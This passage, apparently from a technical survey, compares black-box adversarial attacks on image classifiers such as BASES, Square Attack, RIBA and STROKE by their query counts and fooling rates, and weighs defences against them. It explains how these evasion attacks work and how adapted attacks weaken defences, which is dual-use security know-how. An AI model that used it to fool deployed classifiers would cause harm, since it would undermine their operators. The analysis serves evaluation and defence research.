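| BASES | untargeted, VGG-19 | 99.8% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| TREMBA | untargeted, VGG-19 | 99.7% | 2.4 | not applicable | 3.9 |
| BASES | targeted, VGG-19 | 95.9% | 3.0 | 4.9 | 23.4 |
| BASES | targeted, DenseNet-121 | 99.4% | 1.8 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| Transfer, then Square Attack | targeted, VGG-19 | 64.7% | 34.1 | not applicable | 199 |
| Transfer, then Square Attack | targeted, DenseNet-121 | 83.8% | 24.5 | not applicable | 101 |

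In untargeted attacks on VGG-19, TREMBA uses 1.8 times as many queries as BASES if every failure counts as 500 queries, and three times as many if each attack's failures count as its own query limit. These ratios depend on two failed images for BASES and three for TREMBA, so they are very uncertain. Counting failures matters more for BASES's targeted attack on VGG-19, which failed on 41 of 1,000 images.

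Cai and colleagues don't say whether they removed images that the victim model already misclassified. Their ImageNet models correctly labelled 89.1% of the unaltered images on average, from 68.8% for SqueezeNet-1.1 to 96.8% for ConvNeXt-Small. A typical victim model would therefore mislabel about 109 of the 1,000 images without any attack.

Keeping these images would have made all the attacks look better, but BASES least. If each of the 109 counted as a success with one query, removing them would raise BASES's average from 1.2 to about 1.22, TREMBA's from 5.9 to about 6.5, and a GFCS average of 15 to about 16.7. BASES's lead would grow slightly, but its first-query fooling rate would fall from 94% to about 93%.

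### Near and distant target classes

BASES can reach almost any class at this perturbation limit. Cai and colleagues tested three ways of choosing the target class, using 100 images against DenseNet-121.

| Target class | Average probability before the attack | Fooling rate | Average queries | Most queries on one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring wrong class | 0.08 | 100% | 1.02 | 2 |
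| Target supplied with the image | 0.000009 | 100% | 1.64 | 13 |
| Least likely class | 0.00000002 | 97% | 2.20 | 15 |

For the highest-scoring wrong class, 98 attacks succeeded with one query and two needed a second. The average of 1.02 queries is slightly lower than BASES's untargeted average of 1.2 on all 1,000 images. In the untargeted attack, each surrogate's margin loss can favour a different wrong class, so the surrogates may push the image in different directions, which a shared target prevents. However, the two averages come from different sets of images, and the gap is small.

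The result agrees with Tariolle and Yger's finding that a single near class can be about as useful to an attacker as being allowed to reach any class. Targeting even the least likely class adds little to the average query count, provided the attacker has 20 suitable surrogates and a perturbation limit of 16/255. Counting the three failed attacks for that target as 50 queries each raises its average from 2.20 to 3.6.

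### The claim about many classes

Cai and colleagues offer little evidence for their remark that untargeted attacks are easy "especially when the number of classes is large". They report that BASES has a fooling rate of more than 99% on ImageNet, which confirms that the attack is easy on a dataset with 1,000 classes, but they didn't vary the number of classes.

In the first version of their paper, Cai and colleagues also give a different explanation, which does not involve the number of classes. They write that untargeted transfer is considered easy because a perturbation can push a network's internal features in unrelated directions. They contrast an untargeted transfer rate of up to 87.9% for one earlier method with about 20% at best for targeted transfer.

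The results on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, don't support the claim either. BASES fooled all three classifiers on every image, with an average of 1.0 queries. On ImageNet, with five times as many classes and twice the perturbation limit, the average was 1.2. The two tests also differ in image size, surrogates and training, so the slightly higher average on ImageNet isn't evidence against the claim.

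For the TinyImageNet comparison, Cai and colleagues took the figures for competing attacks from *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (Ma, Chen and Yong, 2020). That paper introduced the Simulator Attack, which trains a network to predict a victim model's scores and uses those predictions in place of some queries. The table gives the results on DenseNet-121.

| Attack | Untargeted: average queries (fooling rate) | Targeted: average queries (fooling rate) |
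|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,306 (74.3%) | 4,625 (88.5%) |
| Bandits | 964 (99.2%) | 2,724 (85.1%) |
| Simulator Attack | 811 (99.4%) | 1,959 (89.8%) |
| BASES | 1.0 (100%) | 1.5 (100%) |

The two attacks that use surrogates had the same 16 networks. Ma and colleagues used them to train the simulator, while BASES calculates their gradients for the image under attack. BASES's 811-fold lead in the untargeted setting here mostly reflects the difference between using a transferred perturbation and estimating gradients starting from the unaltered image. Its average query count rounds to 1.0, so at least 95% of the images needed no adjustment of the weights.

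On the two ResNeXt-101 classifiers, NES had a fooling rate of about 88% for targeted attacks, which must reach a chosen class, and 45% for untargeted ones. Under equal conditions, the untargeted rate should be at least as high, since every targeted success also satisfies the untargeted goal. But the untargeted tests used an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and the targeted tests an ℓ2 limit of 4.6. A TinyImageNet picture has 12,288 values, so a perturbation that changes all of them by 8/255 has an ℓ2 size of only about 3.5. The targeted attack could therefore use every perturbation allowed in the untargeted tests, and many larger ones.

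The two versions of NES also had different starting points. Ma and colleagues started targeted NES from an image of the target class and gradually brought it closer to the original. In their CIFAR experiments, where both goals had the same limit, untargeted NES had the higher fooling rate in 12 of 16 comparisons. Its rate was lower in the other four, probably because of the different starting points.

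### Ten classes against a hundred

The same CIFAR experiments are a better test of the claim than anything in the BASES paper. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images, all colour photographs of the same size, divided into 10 and 100 classes respectively. Ma and colleagues attacked the same four network designs on both datasets, with the same limits on perturbation and queries. The table gives the average query counts for Bandits with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, with fooling rates in brackets.

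| Network | Untargeted, 10 classes | Untargeted, 100 classes | Targeted, 10 classes | Targeted, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet-272 | 1,015 (99.6%) | 266 (100%) | 2,830 (84.5%) | 3,222 (81.2%) |
| GDAS | 391 (100%) | 209 (100%) | 1,755 (98.3%) | 2,798 (92.5%) |
| WRN-28 | 611 (99.4%) | 262 (99.8%) | 2,037 (76.9%) | 3,353 (72.4%) |
| WRN-40 | 542 (99.9%) | 260 (99.8%) | 2,128 (79.8%) | 3,465 (56.0%) |

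With 100 classes instead of ten, the untargeted attack needed a quarter to half as many queries, while the targeted attack needed more queries and fooled fewer images. Extra classes would produce this pattern if they put some wrong label closer to the image without bringing an arbitrary target closer. The average query counts for untargeted attacks under this limit fell for all six attacks on all four networks. The targeted results were less consistent. On PyramidNet-272, the three other attacks in the targeted test fooled more images with 100 classes than with ten.

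The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, and networks usually classify it less accurately. Its images may therefore start closer to a decision boundary for reasons other than the number of boundaries.

Ma and colleagues drew 1,000 validation images at random, and any that the networks already mislabelled would have made CIFAR-100 look easier to attack. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If a fifth of the images needed no queries, the average would fall by a fifth, but the Bandits averages fell by 47% to 74%. These results are stronger evidence for the effect of K than the ImageNet figures in the BASES paper, and they extend the comparison from 10 classes to 100.

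### A commercial service, a transformer and computing time

Cai and colleagues also ran untargeted BASES on Google Cloud Vision. It fooled the service on 91 of 100 images, using an average of 2.9 queries. The 95% confidence interval for the fooling rate runs from about 84% to 95%, much narrower than the interval for Huang and Zhang's ten-image test of TREMBA. The two tests used different images and took place years apart, so we can't use them to rank the attacks. Cai and colleagues have released their images and the service's responses, so others can check the labels.

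If the attacker also gave up after 50 queries here, counting 50 queries for each of the nine failures would raise the average from 2.9 to about 7.

BASES does worse when the surrogates resemble the victim model less. In a targeted attack on a vision transformer, querying raised the fooling rate from 18% to 63%, compared with 96% or more on the three convolutional victim models. Of the 20 surrogates, 19 were convolutional networks and one was a transformer, ViT-B-16.

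To keep the query count low, BASES also does a lot of computation per query. Ten PGD steps on 20 surrogates require 200 gradient calculations for every query, and Cai and colleagues report about 18 seconds per query. An untargeted attack takes about 22 seconds on average, and an attack that uses all 50 queries takes 15 minutes. This may be worthwhile for an attacker who pays for queries or fears detection. In contrast, TREMBA produces its first perturbation with a single pass through its trained generator.

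### Later tests and related methods

A limited search found only one rerun of BASES by another team, and in it TREMBA outperformed BASES, reversing the original result. Djilani and colleagues ran each attack's original code on 5,000 ImageNet images against an undefended ResNet-50, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, a quarter of the limit in the original comparison. BASES, with ten surrogates, fooled the classifier on 81.1% of images, compared with 89.6% for TREMBA with four surrogates and more than 87% for LGV, a pure transfer attack.

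The rerun reports fooling rates but no average query counts, so BASES could still need fewer queries on the images it fools. The rerun shows that BASES's near-perfect fooling rate depends on a generous perturbation limit or a larger ensemble, but it changed both, so we can't tell which matters more.

Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, BASES succeeded on only 2.8% of images. In another test, BASES and TREMBA both already fooled an undefended network on more than 99.5% of images. When Djilani and colleagues doubled the query limit against a defended network in that test, BASES's fooling rate rose only from 13.8% to 14.1%, while TREMBA's rose from 32.7% to 37.8%. This difference fits Cai and colleagues' remark that TREMBA gains more from a long search.

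The choice of surrogates had a much larger effect. When Djilani and colleagues replaced the ordinary surrogates with adversarially trained ones, BASES's fooling rate on Swin-L, a strongly defended transformer, rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. On the undefended ResNet-50 it fell to 17.9%, while TREMBA's fell only to 67.5%. Reweighting evidently can't compensate when all the surrogates are unlike the victim model.

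*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) describes a transfer attack that reduces the resources a large ensemble needs by running only some of the surrogates at each step. In one test, using three of four surrogates at a time instead of all four reduced memory use from 18.4 to 13.3 gigabytes and kept the average fooling rate over eight victim models at 45.2%. The perturbations fooled VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 on 79% and 78% of images, but two vision transformers on only 30% and 34%. BASES could in principle use the same method inside its perturbation machine.

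*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) lists BASES among earlier attacks that combine surrogates with queries, but compares its method with GFCS instead. GreedyPixel uses a surrogate's gradient only to decide which pixels to try first. For each pixel, it tests all eight combinations of +ε and −ε in the three colour channels and keeps the best. One full pass over a 32 × 32 image takes 8,192 queries, and one over a 224 × 224 image would take 401,408. GreedyPixel uses these queries to keep the number of changed pixels small, which is not what BASES uses its queries for.

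*Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (August 2026) criticises transfer attacks that fix the surrogate and the starting point in advance and optimise only the perturbation. Its method optimises all three together in a nested optimisation. BASES also nests one search inside another, but its outer search depends on the victim model's scores, which a pure transfer attack doesn't have.

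## Query counts of attacks without a surrogate model

BASES needs only about one query per image because the attacker uses surrogate models to nearly finish the perturbation before querying the victim model. Without surrogate models, an attacker can learn about the victim model only by querying it. The broadest comparison of such attacks is BlackboxBench, in which Zheng and colleagues ran 29 query-based attacks with shared code. The benchmark appeared in a journal in 2025, but its newest attacks date from 2023.

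### The benchmark's conditions

Of the 29 attacks, 16 use the victim model's scores and 13 use only its predicted label. Eleven of those 16 need no surrogate model.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Images | the 10,000 test images | 1,000 validation images, one per class |
| Ordinary victim models | ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception-V3, DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception-V3, ConvNeXt, ViT-B/16 |
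| Their accuracy on unaltered images | about 94% | 74% to 84% |
| Adversarially trained victim models | two wide ResNets | three ResNet-50s |

The query limit is 10,000 for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. On ImageNet, the perturbation limit is 0.03 in the ℓ∞ norm or 3 in the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ2 limit is much tighter, because changing all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image by 0.03 gives an ℓ2 norm of 11.6, almost four times the limit. For targeted attacks, the target is the class in the middle of the victim model's ranking of classes by likelihood for the image.

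Zheng and colleagues sort the surrogate-free score-based attacks into those that search at random and those that estimate a gradient. Square Attack did best in the first group. SignHunter, which flips the sign of the perturbation in one region of the image after another, did best in the second. Two attacks with surrogates, MCG and P-RGF, beat both Square Attack and SignHunter. At the smallest perturbation limit, 1/255, the advantage disappeared, and Square Attack fooled the classifier on 31% of images, the same share as MCG.

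At the largest perturbation limit, 32/255, NES fooled 79% of images, while every other score-based attack fooled all of them. This is hard to reconcile with Huang and Zhang's results, in which NES fooled more than 99% of images at a quarter of that limit. They allowed 50,000 queries instead of 10,000, but their highest average was 1,255 queries, so at most one image in eight can have needed more than 10,000. Different settings or victim models are a more likely explanation than the query limit.

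### Where the queries go

Square Attack starts from random vertical stripes that already use the full perturbation limit, ε. It then tries random squares, shifting each colour channel inside a square to +ε or −ε from the original image. Most queries test squares that don't improve the loss, and the attacker discards these, but each accepted square changes many pixels at once.

SimBA changes the image along one direction at a time, for example a single pixel value or a wave-like pattern. The directions are all perpendicular to each other, so k accepted steps of length s give a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of s√k. With steps of 0.2, the attacker needs 225 accepted steps, and therefore at least 225 queries, to reach an ℓ2 size of 3. SimBA uses most of its queries to build up the perturbation in these small steps.

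Bandits keeps a running estimate v of the gradient and corrects it with two queries per step, compared with 50 for the NES attack described earlier. The attacker draws a random pattern u and queries the image shifted slightly along v + δu and along v − δu, where δ is a small number. The difference between the two losses shows whether v should contain more or less of u. The attacker corrects v, moves the image along it, and keeps the corrected estimate for the next step.

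Bandits also uses the same gradient estimate for neighbouring pixels in a block. With blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, it has to estimate 9,408 values for a 224 × 224 colour image instead of 150,528. Early queries mainly improve a poor estimate, and they are worthwhile only if the gradient changes slowly enough for the estimate to remain useful.

### Counts on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Zheng and colleagues show their results for individual attacks mostly as plots, with full tables on the benchmark's website. Other papers print comparable numbers. The most recent, *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* by Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), tests SimBA and Square Attack alongside a new attack. All perturbation limits in the table use the ℓ∞ norm.

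| Attack | Goal | Dataset | ε | Fooling rate | Average queries | Test by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | untargeted | ImageNet | 0.031 | over 99% | 872 to 1,255 | Huang and Zhang |
| NES | targeted | ImageNet | 0.05 | 99.2% | 11,550 (median) | Ilyas and colleagues |
| Bandits | untargeted | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 99.4% to 100% | 391 to 1,015 | Ma and colleagues |
| Bandits | targeted | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 76.9% to 98.3% | 1,755 to 2,830 | Ma and colleagues |
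| SimBA | untargeted | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 99.8% | 233 | Krone and colleagues |
| SimBA | untargeted | ImageNet | 0.05 | 80.4% and 84.8% | 1,154 and 1,567 | Krone and colleagues |
| Square Attack | untargeted | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 100% | 147 | Krone and colleagues |
| Square Attack | untargeted | ImageNet | 0.05 | 99.6% and 99.9% | 204 and 221 | Krone and colleagues |

Only rows from the same test can be ranked fairly. On the same images, Square Attack needed 37% fewer queries than SimBA on CIFAR-10 and 82% to 86% fewer on ImageNet, where it also succeeded on far more images. Square Attack's average of 2,317 queries for targeted attacks comes from the test by Suya and colleagues, which used different conditions.

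Comparing the two datasets shows very little about the effect of the number of classes. SimBA's average is five to seven times as high on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, although ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes and the attacker had a higher perturbation limit. Square Attack's average is only 1.4 to 1.5 times as high. Both attacks were tested on the same victim models and images, so the difference between these ratios must come from how the attacks search. SimBA has far more directions to try on a large image, whereas Square Attack can use squares that cover the same share of an image whatever the image's size.

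Even for a single attack, whether the query count rises or falls from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet depends on the victim model. Square Attack's median was 67 queries on the CIFAR-10 classifier. On two ImageNet classifiers with the same 1,000 classes, it was 31 for an Inception-v3 and 102 for a vision transformer.

Image size is also a problem. Zheng and colleagues resized ImageNet photographs to between 32 × 32 and 400 × 400 pixels and found that attacks succeeded less often on the small ones. They explain that an attacker with fewer values to change has to go further to cross a decision boundary. This would make CIFAR-10, with its 32 × 32 images, harder to attack for a reason unrelated to its ten classes. Their result may be partly due to counting only images that the classifier still labelled correctly after shrinking, which may be the ones it classified with the most confidence.

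### Losing the scores

Without scores, an attacker has to locate the decision boundary by trial. Finding the distance to the boundary along one direction to within a thousandth of the starting range takes ten queries, each of which halves the range. In 2018 tests by Ilyas and colleagues, the median query count was more than 200 times as high without scores, though newer label-only methods need far fewer queries. The best label-only attack in BlackboxBench, CISA, gets its efficiency from a surrogate model. Zheng and colleagues rank RayS first among the random-search methods, which don't use a surrogate. RayS searches a fixed set of directions for the one in which the boundary is nearest.

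### A reinforcement-learning attack from September 2026

RIBA, an attack by Krone and colleagues, is designed to make better use of each query by training two small models during the attack. The critic predicts how well a perturbation will work. The actor is a normal distribution with a mean and a spread for each value of the perturbation, and the attacker draws new perturbations from it.

After five random perturbations, each round has three parts:

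1. Draw a perturbation from the actor and query the victim model with it. If the label is wrong, the attack has succeeded.
2. Store the perturbation and its reward, then update the critic 40 times on the stored pairs.
3. Update the actor 120 times so that it produces perturbations the critic rates highly, while keeping some randomness.

Each round takes one query, because the 160 updates run on the attacker's own computer. The critic is a rough substitute for the victim model on this one image, and the attacker resets it for the next image.

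The reward is the margin loss on log probabilities with its sign reversed. When Krone and colleagues used plain probabilities instead, the average number of queries on CIFAR-10 rose from 107 to 579. Log probabilities can give a much clearer signal. If the correct class falls from 0.9999 to 0.999 and the best wrong class rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the difference between the probabilities shrinks by only 0.0018, but the difference between their logarithms drops from 9.2 to 6.9.

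The tests covered 9,498 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 ImageNet images per victim model, all correctly labelled, with a limit of 10,000 queries.

| Victim model | Attack | Fooling rate | Median | Mean over successes | Failure-adjusted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Square Attack | 100% | 67 | 147 | 147 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | RIBA | 100% | 50 | 107 | 107 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Square Attack | 99.6% | 31 | 221 | 260 |
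| Inception-v3, ImageNet | RIBA | 99.2% | 66 | 239 | 317 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Square Attack | 99.9% | 102 | 204 | 214 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | RIBA | 100% | 79 | 311 | 311 |

RIBA is clearly better on CIFAR-10, but Krone and colleagues tuned its settings on that dataset and the same ResNet-18, while they ran the rival attacks with the settings suggested for those attacks. On the vision transformer, RIBA's median query count is 22.5% lower than Square Attack's, as the abstract reports, but its mean is 52% higher. An attacker who has one image and wants to make few queries might prefer RIBA there, while one with a thousand images would use fewer queries in total with Square Attack.

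On Inception-v3, the hardest 5% of images took an average of 2,779 queries with Square Attack and 2,069 with RIBA. These images account for about 63% of the queries in Square Attack's successful attacks and about 43% in RIBA's. Krone and colleagues conclude that RIBA is better on difficult images. However, RIBA failed on eight images and Square Attack on four, and the comparison omits these hardest cases if it excludes failures, as the paper's other averages do.

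RIBA can also send several perturbations at once, since none of them depends on the classifier's answer to another. In batches of eight, it contacted the CIFAR-10 classifier 24 times per image instead of 107. This saves time but uses more queries, about 192 instead of 107.

### Strokes instead of faint noise

*STROKE*, from October 2026, drops the requirement that every pixel change only slightly. The attack paints small opaque rectangles, or strokes, on the image and leaves all other pixels unchanged. In the main untargeted tests, the strokes are 24 pixels long and one or two wide, and together they cover a nominal 1% or 2% of the image. For a 224 × 224 image, 2% is about 1,000 pixels, or 21 of the wider strokes if none overlap. A black pixel inside a stroke can become white, which an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 rules out, so the attack's query counts can't be ranked against those of Square Attack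 or RIBA.

For each new stroke, the attack tries 25 random positions, angles and colours, one query each, and keeps the best. Once the strokes cover enough of the image, it removes them one at a time and searches for a better replacement for each. On a ResNet-50, with slightly shorter strokes, this second stage raised the fooling rate from 64.0% to 84.6% at the 1% setting.

| Victim model (2% setting, limit 10,000) | Untargeted: fooling rate | Untargeted: failure-adjusted mean | Targeted: fooling rate | Targeted: failure-adjusted mean |
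|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.4% | 796 | 43.0% | 7,544 |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 176 | 80.0% | 4,417 |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.2% | 1,131 | 70.8% | 5,684 |

These averages include failures, unlike most of those above. Counting only successes, the untargeted mean on ResNet-50 would be about 646 queries. In a rerun on the same images, Patch-RS, an older attack that places a single patch, fooled the classifier on 92.4% of them with a mean of 1,557 queries. That comparison slightly favours the stroke attack, because its 2% coverage is an average over all the images under attack. If the attack succeeds on half the images with 0.5% covered, it can cover up to 3.5% of the others before it stops adding strokes.

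*STROKE* also compares attacks on ten and a hundred classes. On ResNet-50 classifiers with a 5% area setting, untargeted attacks needed an average of 56 queries on CIFAR-10 and 46 on CIFAR-100, and fooled the classifier on every image. For targeted attacks, the average rose from 186 queries on CIFAR-10 to 1,551 on CIFAR-100, and the success rate fell from 100% to 80.8%.

Two rival patch attacks also needed 36% and 37% fewer queries for untargeted attacks with a hundred classes. Ma and colleagues' experiments with faint noise showed the same pattern. Images that the network already mislabels can't inflate STROKE's own figures, because the attack has to change the network's initial label, whatever it is. But networks usually have lower confidence in their predictions on CIFAR-100, which could also explain a fall from 56 to 46 queries.

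### Defences that alter the scores

Score-based attacks depend on knowing whether a change to the image helped. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) removes that knowledge by altering the reported margin after the classifier has chosen a label. The label never changes, so accuracy on ordinary images stays the same.

The defence divides the range of margins into intervals of length 6 and each interval into narrow alternating bands. As the true margin falls, the reported margin falls in half of the bands and rises in the others. For example, if an attack lowers the true margin from 8.95 to 8.85, the reported margin drops from 9.87 to 6.95 with the settings in the paper's main tests, and the attacker keeps the change. Lowering the true margin further to 8.60 raises the reported margin to 7.02, so the attacker rejects that change. The attacker would also reject any other true margin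 between 6 and 8.85, because the defence reports all of them as higher than 6.95.

Fu and colleagues tested the defence with Square Attack on 1,000 correctly labelled ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and at most 2,500 queries. They also ran versions of the attack adapted to defences of this kind. The last column gives the results for the most successful version. All figures are fooling rates.

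| Victim model | No defence | With the defence | With the defence, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 98.4% | 27.7% | 39.1% |
| RegNet-Y | 96.9% | 23.6% | 33.7% |
| MaxViT-T | 84.9% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

The adapted attacks matter for judging a defence. One version of AAA, an earlier method that also alters the margin, held the ordinary Square Attack to 26.6% on the WideResNet, slightly better than the new defence. An adapted attack reached 77.8% against the same version of AAA.

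The paper gives no average query counts, but the failed attacks set a lower bound on the mean. If each failure is counted as 2,500 queries, the mean over all attacks is above 1,800 on the defended WideResNet. On the undefended WideResNet, failures add only 40 queries to the mean.

A test limited to 2,500 queries can't show whether a defence stops an attack or only delays it. In the same tests, adding random noise to the input cut Square Attack's fooling rate on the WideResNet from 98.4% to 53.6% or less. Zheng and colleagues, who allowed 100,000 queries for targeted attacks, found that this kind of noise mainly increased the number of queries attacks needed and reduced their success little. For a randomised version of their defence, Fu and colleagues prove that the success rate can't exceed 3.1%, even with unlimited queries, if no step changes the true margin by more than 1. The proof covers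 only the ordinary attack and images whose margin starts at 6 or more. The measured rate of 27.7% is much higher, so many images or steps must fall outside those assumptions.

The choice of attack is another limitation. Fu and colleagues used only Square Attack because, they say, BlackboxBench identifies it as the strongest, but the benchmark ranks it first only among random-search attacks. They also tried Bandits and SignHunter in initial tests and found both too weak to be informative.

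The protection distorts the scores that users receive. If the scores are logits, a near tie of 52% to 48% between two classes can appear as 87% to 13%. The gradient-confusion defence of Javeri and colleagues, described earlier, also alters the scores, but it targets gradient estimates such as those of NES and Bandits.

### What an attacker needs today

A few hundred queries per image are enough for most untargeted attacks with faint noise on an undefended classifier that returns its scores. In the 2026 tests of Square Attack and RIBA, half of the successes took about 100 queries or fewer, and both attacks succeeded on over 99% of images within 10,000 queries. The hardest few per cent of images can still take thousands of queries. If the attacker chooses which wrong label the classifier must return, a typical image also takes thousands.

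Adversarial training affects the fooling rate more than the query count. Zheng and colleagues found that targeted attacks on adversarially trained models used about as many queries as on an ordinary ResNet-50 but succeeded much less often. Krone and colleagues ran RIBA against one of the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers available and fooled it on 18 of 100 images, with a mean of 1,117 queries on those 18. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries raises the mean over all 100 images to about 8,400.

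More queries would probably not have helped much. PGD, which follows the exact gradient, also fooled 18% of the images after 10,000 steps. Most of the other images may have no perturbation within the limit that fools the classifier, or none that either attack can find.

Adversarial training protects against the kind of change used in training. *STROKE* fooled two adversarially trained ResNet-50s on every image, with averages of 381 and 243 queries, fewer than the 796 it needed on the ordinary ResNet-50. PatchGuard, a defence designed for visible patches, did better when combined with a network restricted to small image regions. The combination held the fooling rate to 55.2% and raised the failure-adjusted mean to 4,817 queries.
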